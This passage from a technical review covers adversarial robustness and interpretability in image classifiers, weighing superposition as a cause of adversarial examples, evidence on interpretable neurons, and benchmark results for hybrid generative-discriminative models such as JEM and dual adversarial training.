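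*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* extended the experiment to 100 features and 20 hidden units. The researchers varied how often each feature was active, because rarely active features lead to more superposition. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip when the network stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. They also tested the reverse link and found that adversarial training reduced superposition, roughly halving the average overlap. But some of these networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

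They couldn't control superposition in a real image classifier, so they looked for indirect signs of it in versions of ResNet-18 with and without adversarial training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the classifier's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The autoencoder rebuilt the robust classifiers' activations with smaller errors, which would make sense if those classifiers had less superposition. PGD attacks also increased the number of active features in the last layer from 126 to 351. Both results fit the theory, but neither shows that reducing superposition would make a real classifier more robust.

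### How strong is the link to adversarial examples?

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled superposition more directly. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the right label is the class with the most evidence. The network squeezes the evidence through a layer with a limited number of dimensions. With $W$ for the weights leading into this layer, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ for the directions that represent classes $j$ and $k$, the best small change for turning $j$ into $k$ is proportional to

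$$W^\top(w_k-w_j)$$

The changes PGD found closely matched this formula, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attacks failed.

This last result is less impressive than it sounds, because a network with enough capacity can learn to compare the evidence correctly. Any change that alters its answer then also alters the right answer, so by definition it has no adversarial examples. The experiment does show that limiting the capacity of an otherwise robust network can create adversarial examples, but for photographs, no one has a rule that gives the right answer for every possible image.

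They also tested vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, a more realistic kind of network. They measured how an attack from one class to another also pushed the image towards or away from the other eight classes, and compared this with the effects predicted from the overlaps between class directions. With two dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation was 0.89. With ten dimensions it fell to 0.16, but attacks still succeeded, so something other than overlap between classes must have helped them, perhaps superposition in earlier layers or an unrelated cause. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

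Their theory does help explain why attacks on one network often fool another. In the artificial task, 98% of attacks transferred when the data led different networks to arrange their features in the same way, but only 5% did when the data allowed different arrangements.

If superposition were the main cause of adversarial examples, training that makes networks more robust should reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that this isn't always so. They used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a layer and calculated each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation. They then defined the effective number of features, and superposition as that number per neuron:

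$$F=e^{-\sum_i p_i\log p_i},\qquad \psi=\frac{F}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of neurons. Five equally active features in two neurons give $F=5$ and $\psi=2.5$.

In networks with ample capacity and a simple task, adversarial training could increase the number of effective features while making the network more robust. With harder tasks or less capacity, it reduced that number. The first result contradicts the simple version of the theory, in which more superposition always means more vulnerability. A subtler version could still be true, since $\psi$ measures the number of features per neuron and not how badly they interfere.

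Evidence from sparse autoencoders also calls for caution. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks that haven't learned anything.

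### Neurons may be cleaner than they looked

Superposition became a popular explanation because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that he and other researchers had misread this evidence.

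InceptionV1's last layer originally seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but didn't mix unrelated things.

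This is important evidence about the claim because InceptionV1 is a discriminative model. If changes in architecture were enough to make it readable, the opacity didn't come from training to predict labels. However, the essay is informal and is presented as a working hypothesis. The result would be stronger if other people had judged the neurons without knowing which network they came from.

Cammarata also studied Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In a preliminary estimate, roughly 90% of these had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Some jobs seem unrelated until one sees how the neuron developed. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself". The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

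In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of neurons can predict what the neurons do. This is a better safeguard against explanations that merely sound plausible. The researchers had AI agents write a short description of each neuron studied in another Qwen model. A second model, given only the description, could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. However, random text is an easy comparison, and the descriptions worked best for strong activations.

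Anthropic published a similar result in November 2026. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't prove that every neuron has a single meaning, because a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions.

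These results don't favour either training goal, since neurons now look readable both in language models, which are generative, and in the retrained image classifier. Readable neurons also don't make a whole model easy to understand, because a model can need more of them for each token than anyone could follow by hand. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss within 2.9% of normal. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

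Clean neurons don't rule out superposition elsewhere in the network either. In a transformer, neurons read from and write to a shared channel called the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in this channel but not in the neurons, partly because the channel needs compression much more. Stevinson's team designed their narrow layer to imitate this channel. If Linsefors is right, superposition could still help attackers even though it isn't what makes neurons hard to read. Opacity and adversarial examples would then have partly different causes.

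## Do hybrid models solve the problems in practice?

If the claim is right, the generative part of a hybrid model should make it more robust and easier to explain than an ordinary classifier. Early hybrids resisted attacks better than ordinary networks but much worse than adversarially trained ones. Newer hybrids have caught up by using adversarial training, and their generative parts add little or no further robustness. Generative models have helped more by supplying extra training images for discriminative classifiers.

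### How hybrids combine the two goals

Some hybrids, such as the invertible classifier of Mackowiak and colleagues, compute the label and the density from the same features and minimise a weighted sum of the two losses. Bishop and Lasserre proposed a looser blend that only pulls two sets of parameters towards each other. Sharing all the features is simple, but the two tasks may need different ones. For example, a dog's outline may be enough to predict the label, but the density also depends on the details of the grass behind it.

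JEM doesn't even have a separate output for the density, because its logits define that too.

Zhao and colleagues instead kept most of a trained discriminative network and put a generative classifier on top. This classifier models the network's features together with the original image.

### JEM and its successors

Grathwohl and colleagues reported that training on the joint distribution improved calibration, robustness and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Their network labelled 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and could also generate images, with a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 38.4. Lower scores are better, and the best specialised generators now score below 2.

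JEM's robustness varies a lot between tests. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists an accuracy of 40.5% against changes with a length of up to 0.5, while Chen and colleagues measured 26.4% with the same limit. For changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 4.3% for JEM and 0% for an ordinary network.

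Later versions of JEM mostly aimed at more stable training and better images. JEM++ starts its sampling from a Gaussian approximation of each class. SADA-JEM searches for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. It reached 95.5% accuracy and an FID of 9.4, both much better than JEM's, but its accuracy under attack was lower, at 31.9% compared with 40.5%.

EGC, a larger hybrid based on a diffusion model, fits the same pattern. It generates good images, with an FID of 6.05 on ImageNet, but it is easy to fool. Its ImageNet accuracy falls from 78.9% to 13.6% under adversarial changes with a length of up to 3, while an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a twentieth as many parameters keeps 40.0%.

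Adversarially trained classifiers, on the other hand, are already fair image generators, which *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) explains in terms of energy. In the comparison by Yin and colleagues, one such classifier had an FID of 28.4 on CIFAR-10, better than JEM's, although no one had trained it to generate images. (It had some help, because it started from real photographs of other things and altered them.)

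*Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (Korst and Asadulaev, 2022) combines the two methods. It generates an image by running an adversarial attack on random noise until the noise fits a class, then refining the result with Langevin steps. Korst and Asadulaev report more stable training, better robustness and better images than JEM's, but Yin and colleagues list the model's FID, a measure of image quality, as 41.2, slightly worse than JEM's.

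### Dual adversarial training

Yin and colleagues replaced Langevin sampling altogether. They start with an adversarially trained classifier and then repeat these steps:

1. Take a photograph from an unrelated collection and pick one of the classes.
2. Change the photograph in up to 40 or 50 steps of fixed length, each of which lowers its energy for that class.
3. Train the network to give the altered photograph a high energy and real training images a low one.
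4. In the same update, attack some training images and train the network to label them correctly.

With $x$ for a real image, $x'$ for an altered photograph and $\sigma$ for the S-shaped curve that turns a number into a probability, the loss for step 3 is

$$-\log\sigma(-E(x))-\log\big(1-\sigma(-E(x'))\big)$$

The network learns to distinguish real training images from altered photographs, and the loss has less effect as the network improves. A real image with an energy of 0 has a weight of 0.5 in the update, but one with an energy of −5 has a weight of only 0.007. JEM's loss doesn't reduce the weight in this way, so its energies can reach extreme values.

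The price is that the network no longer learns a density, even in theory. Yin and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the energy would be exactly 0 for every image that can occur in the data, however common or rare. Each logit would then equal $\log p(y|x)$. An ideal JEM sets the overall level of the logits by $\log p(x)$, whereas this method sets it to the same value for all possible images. Strictly speaking, then, it learns which images can occur and not how likely they are. (Real training takes a limited number of steps, so the network may pick up some information about frequency anyway.)

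Here are the results with and without the generative part. The attacker could make changes of length up to 0.5 on CIFAR and 3 on ImageNet. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Data | Training | Accuracy | Under attack | FID | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial only | 92.4% | 75.7% | 28.4 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dual | 91.9% | 75.8% | 9.1 | 1.7% |
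| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial only | 72.2% | 47.8% | 23.6 | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Dual | 65.8% | 45.9% | 10.7 | 18.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Adversarial only | 64.9% | 40.0% | 15.1 | 9.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Dual | 61.3% | 40.0% | 6.9 | 15.0% |

(The ImageNet calibration errors come from versions that generate slightly smaller images.)

The generative part made the images much better but didn't make the classifier more robust. It also made calibration worse and reduced ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The six-point loss on CIFAR-100 contradicts an earlier version of the paper, *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (2025), which concluded that hybrids "are no longer a compromise" in image quality or classification.

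Changing the weights of the two losses on CIFAR-10 had a small effect in the same direction. Accuracy under attack was 75.1% with more weight on the generative loss and 76.0% with more weight on the labels.

Robustness seems to help the generative part of a hybrid model. When Yin and colleagues trained the classification part on unaltered images instead of attacked ones, the gradients of the logits grew by orders of magnitude. Adversarial training keeps these gradients small, which makes the generative training stable.

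The energy wasn't a very good detector of unfamiliar inputs either. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar, it had an AUROC of 0.80. The network's confidence in its label got 0.96, the same as the confidence of the classifier without the generative part. The energy did better than the network's confidence on images of pure noise, with 0.9995 against 0.89. RATIO, an earlier method that trains a classifier to be unsure about unrelated photographs, even adversarially altered ones, got 0.98 on the house numbers without any generative loss.

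### Matching the energies of real and attacked images

Jiang and colleagues measured how much an attack changes an image's energy. The average change was 10.2 in an ordinary network, 5.9 in a JEM, and 1.5 and 1.0 in two adversarially trained networks. The networks with smaller changes were more accurate under attack. The energies of generated images were closer to those of real images in JEMs than in adversarially trained networks. Jiang and colleagues concluded that a network that gives real, attacked and generated images similar energies could be accurate, robust and good at generating images.

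One might reply that this correlation is to be expected, since the energy of an image with a given label is minus the logit for that label. If an attack barely changes the logits, it barely changes the energy and is unlikely to change the label. The size of the gap can also be misleading, because dividing all of a network's logits by ten makes every gap ten times smaller without changing the label the network gives any image.

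Their method, EB-JDAT, adds up three gradients in each update. One is JEM's usual gradient for $p(x)$, with Langevin sampling. Another is the gradient of ordinary adversarial training. The new one comes from a contest over the energy gap between an image $x$ and an attacked version $\tilde x$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\tilde x-x\|\le\epsilon}\big(E(\tilde x)-E(x)\big)\Big]$$

The attacker takes five steps to look for the change that raises the energy most. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower that energy.

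The best version scored 90.4% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 66.1% under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255. (The paper's introduction gives 68.8%, but according to the detailed results that figure is for a 20-step PGD attack.) Nine other adversarial training methods, using the same architecture and no generated images, scored between 50.2% and 55.5%.

The paper also reports results with parts of the method removed. A slightly weaker version with adversarial training alone, and so no generative part, scored 63.0%, which was already more than seven points above the best of the nine rivals. Energy matching raised this to 64.7%, and adding the gradient for $p(x)$ left it at 64.6%. Most of the hybrid's lead must therefore come from some difference in training other than the generative part.

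Energy matching did have other benefits. Training with the adversarial part alone collapsed after 41 of the 100 planned epochs, while the versions with energy matching finished. Energy matching also lowered the FID from 173.5 to 42.6.

### Learning to label and denoise with one network

Thiry and Guth avoided sampling in a different way, by training one network to label noisy images and to remove the noise. The two tasks are related through a formula for the best estimate of a clean image, given a noisy image $\tilde x$ and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$:

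$$D(\tilde x)=\tilde x+\sigma^2\,\nabla_{\tilde x}\log p(\tilde x)$$

For example, suppose the true brightness of a pixel follows a standard normal distribution and the noise has variance 1. The noisy values then have variance 2. At a noisy value of 2, the gradient is therefore −1 and the best estimate of the true brightness is 1.

This means that a network which computes $\log p(\tilde x)$ can remove noise, and learning to remove noise teaches it the density. Thiry and Guth add noise $\sigma\varepsilon$ to a training image, compute its features, and derive the logits and the log-density from those features. The training then minimises

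$$-\log p(y|\tilde x)+\big\|\sigma\nabla_{\tilde x}\log p(\tilde x)+\varepsilon\big\|^2$$

The network, a modified ResNet-18, reached 96.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.1% when trained on labels alone. On ImageNet it reached 68.6%, slightly below the 69.8% of an ordinary ResNet-18. The images it generated were worse than those from standard diffusion models.

The method also gives a neat description of an attack. Write $D(\tilde x,y)$ for the denoised image when the denoiser also receives the label $y$. Then

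$$\nabla_{\tilde x}\log p(y|\tilde x)=\frac{D(\tilde x,y)-D(\tilde x)}{\sigma^2}$$

The left side is the direction in which an attacker would push the image to get the label $y$. The right side shows that this direction consists of the details the denoiser adds when given that label. A classifier is robust if a label that doesn't match the image has little effect on its denoiser's output, and Thiry and Guth argue that training the denoiser encourages this. But an attacker usually works on a clean image, where $\sigma$ is close to zero, and dividing by $\sigma^2$ magnifies even tiny errors.

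The gain was modest. Under PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, the network was more accurate than an ordinary classifier but less accurate than JEM.

### A generative classifier on discriminative features

Zhao and colleagues took features from the middle layers of VGG-16, an older image classifier. The generative part of their model is a variational autoencoder that assumes the label, the attacker's changes $m$ and all other factors $z$ cause an image and its features.

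The combined classifier labelled 92.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, far more than the deep Bayes classifiers it builds on. Under a 30-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 0.05, its accuracy stayed above 80%, while the accuracy of VGG-16 alone fell below 20%. With a limit of 0.1, the combined classifier's accuracy was about 50%.

They didn't use AutoAttack, and their limits are much smaller than the usual length of 0.5, so their results are hard to compare with those of adversarial training. The classifier also draws $m$ and $z$ at random each time it labels an image. They don't report averaging the attacker's gradient over several runs, so the random draws may have hidden some of the classifier's weaknesses.

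The handling of $m$ is also odd. It is set to zero throughout training to avoid adversarial training, and the network meant to infer $m$ from an image doesn't appear in the simplified loss. Yet the finished classifier uses that network to draw values of $m$ when it labels an image. If the network really had no training, those values are close to arbitrary noise, and the robustness can't come from recognising an attacker's changes.

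One comparison suggests that the discriminative features are a weak point. Taking features from later layers of VGG-16 raised accuracy on unaltered images slightly, to 93.0%, but reduced robustness.

### Discriminative classifiers trained with diffusion models

The most robust image classifiers on standard tests are discriminative networks with adversarial training, and many of them learn from images made by diffusion models. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026), the current best on CIFAR-10 is a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million generated images. Its accuracy under attack is about 74%.

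These images help even when the diffusion model was trained only on the classifier's own training set. In that case they can't contain any new information about cats or lorries, so any benefit must come from how the diffusion model generalises. They may help by adding variety, since adversarial training on a small dataset tends to overfit. Huang and colleagues suggest that realism may not be the main reason they help, because generated images are easier to classify than real ones.

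Huang and colleagues went further and also used the diffusion model's internal features during training. For each training image, they attack the classifier and record its features for the attacked image. They also pass a slightly noisy copy of the original through the diffusion model and record the features there. A small extra network $g$ translates between the two, and the loss is

$$L_{\text{adversarial}}-\lambda\cos\big(g(h_{\text{classifier}}),\,h_{\text{diffusion}}\big)$$

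where the cosine is 1 if the two lists of features point in the same direction. This rewards the classifier for keeping its features close to the diffusion model's even under attack. After training, they discard $g$ and the diffusion model, so labelling an image takes no longer than before.

The alignment raised accuracy under attack in every setting tested, but by less when training already used many generated images. On CIFAR-10, it added 2.4 points with no generated images and 0.6 points with 20 million. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, a ConvNeXt-B network scored 49.4% with adversarial training alone, 54.3% with generated images added, and 56.4% with alignment added as well.

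They then tested whether the generative goal was responsible. They replaced the diffusion features with those of a network that had the same encoder but had learned to predict labels from noisy images. With a million generated images, accuracy under attack was 64.1% with the diffusion features, 63.4% with no alignment, and 62.6% with the discriminative features. This suggests that generative training helped the encoder learn something useful that noise and architecture alone didn't. But the differences are small, and the diffusion model had an advantage because it receives the correct label as an input during the classifier's training.

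The classifiers that Yagoda and colleagues built directly on diffusion features, without adversarial training, were less robust and correctly labelled only 71% to 82% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

### The results side by side

This table compares the methods on CIFAR-10. The attack was AutoAttack unless otherwise noted. Each row is mainly comparable with other rows from the same team.

| Method | Tested by | No attack | Length 0.5 | 8/255 per pixel | FID |
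|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | Yin and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues | 92.9% | 40.5% | 4.3% | 38.4 |
| Adversarial training | Yin and colleagues | 92.4% | 75.7% | – | 28.4 |
| Dual adversarial training | Yin and colleagues | 91.9% | 75.8% | – | 9.1 |
| Adversarial training | Jiang and colleagues | 89.0% | – | 63.0% | 173.5 |
| EB-JDAT, same base | Jiang and colleagues | 90.4% | – | 64.6% | 39.7 |
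| EB-JDAT, best version | Jiang and colleagues | 90.4% | – | 66.1% | 27.4 |
| Adversarial training | Huang and colleagues | 84.6% | 62.3% | 55.3% | – |
| With alignment | Huang and colleagues | 89.2% | 66.1% | 57.7% | – |
| With 20 million generated images | Huang and colleagues | 92.4% | 70.3% | 67.3% | – |
| With 20 million images and alignment | Huang and colleagues | 93.2% | 71.8% | 67.9% | – |
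| With 50 million images and alignment | Huang and colleagues | 95.1% | 73.7% | 72.0% | – |
| Classification-denoising network | Thiry and Guth | 96.3% | PGD only | PGD only | – |
| Generative layer on VGG-16 | Zhao and colleagues | 92.5% | PGD, smaller limits | – | – |

Plain adversarial training appears three times with quite different scores, which shows how much the details of training matter. Yin and colleagues trained their networks against changes of length 0.5, while Huang and colleagues trained theirs against changes of 8/255 per pixel. This explains how Yin and colleagues' networks could do better in the "Length 0.5" column than a network trained on 50 million extra images. The last row from Huang and colleagues uses a transformer, unlike the rows above it.

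Generated images also reduce the drop in accuracy on unaltered images that adversarial training usually causes. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) finds that this drop is still substantial when the robust and ordinary networks have the same architecture. It is smallest on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to length 0.5.

### Do hybrids help people understand a classifier?

Zhao and colleagues claim better interpretability as well as better robustness, but two of their three measures of interpretability actually measure robustness: the size of the change needed to fool the classifier, and the number of steps an attack needs to reduce its accuracy to 40%. By these two measures, any network that is hard to attack counts as interpretable, even if no one can make sense of it.

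Their third measure, called ROAR, is more independent. They used a standard heatmap method to find the most important 30% of pixels, replaced these with an average colour, retrained the classifier and measured how much accuracy it lost. A larger loss suggests that the heatmap had found pixels that really mattered. Their classifier scored 0.74 and VGG-16 scored 0.48. They conclude that generative classifiers do consistently better than discriminative ones, but two of the purely generative classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.25, below VGG-16. (The one with 0.25 labelled fewer than half of the unaltered images correctly, so it had less accuracy to lose.)

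Yin and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations, which their network can produce from its own gradients, without a separate diffusion model or a second classifier that might distort the result. At about the same confidence in the new label, the network's altered pictures were closer to real members of the class than RATIO's (FID of 25.5 versus 43.2), with changes only half as large.

That makes the explanations look better. But the two teams disagree on what a good result is, since Zhao and colleagues count a classifier as more interpretable if it takes a larger change to alter the label. Neither team asked people to predict what a classifier would do, find its mistakes or decide when to trust it, so it isn't clear whether users would understand either hybrid better than an ordinary classifier.

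Huang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to examine their ImageNet classifiers. The autoencoders reconstructed the classifiers' activations more accurately when the classifiers had been trained with generated images and alignment. The features were therefore easier to separate, but a smaller reconstruction error doesn't mean that a person could say what each feature represents.

### Cost and use

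Hybrids have become much faster to train since JEM. Thiry and Guth report training theirs on CIFAR-10 in 1.3 hours on one graphics card, compared with 36 hours for JEM and 0.7 for an ordinary classifier (JEM's time comes from the original paper, so the hardware may differ). On ImageNet, their network took 208 hours and the ordinary classifier took 96.

Dual adversarial training takes little extra computation for anyone who already has a robust classifier. On CIFAR-10, each update in the generative stage takes nearly five times as much computation as an ordinary adversarial update. But that stage makes only 26 passes through the data, after 300 passes of adversarial training, so total computation rises by about 41%. For the ImageNet model that generated the best images, a ConvNeXt-L, this stage took 20 hours on eight graphics cards. Unlike a diffusion classifier, the trained model labels an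 image in a single run of the network.

Jiang and colleagues estimate that EB-JDAT takes 67 hours to train on CIFAR-10 with one graphics card, while adversarial training with a million generated images takes about 1,438 hours and is slightly less robust. If other teams can reproduce this, it could help people with small budgets. The only larger images they tested were 64 by 64 pixels, from 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy on these was 63.0% without an attack and 32.4% with one.

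The CIFAR-10 network with 74% accuracy under attack took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a projection by the same team that accuracy under attack will level off at about 90% with this kind of training, and that reaching that level would take around $10^{30}$ operations, a billion times as many. Generated images also raise the provable accuracy of networks whose design guarantees some robustness, by up to 8 percentage points, but each additional image helps less there too.

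All of these results come from standard research datasets, and none of the papers on these hybrids describes one in commercial or medical use.
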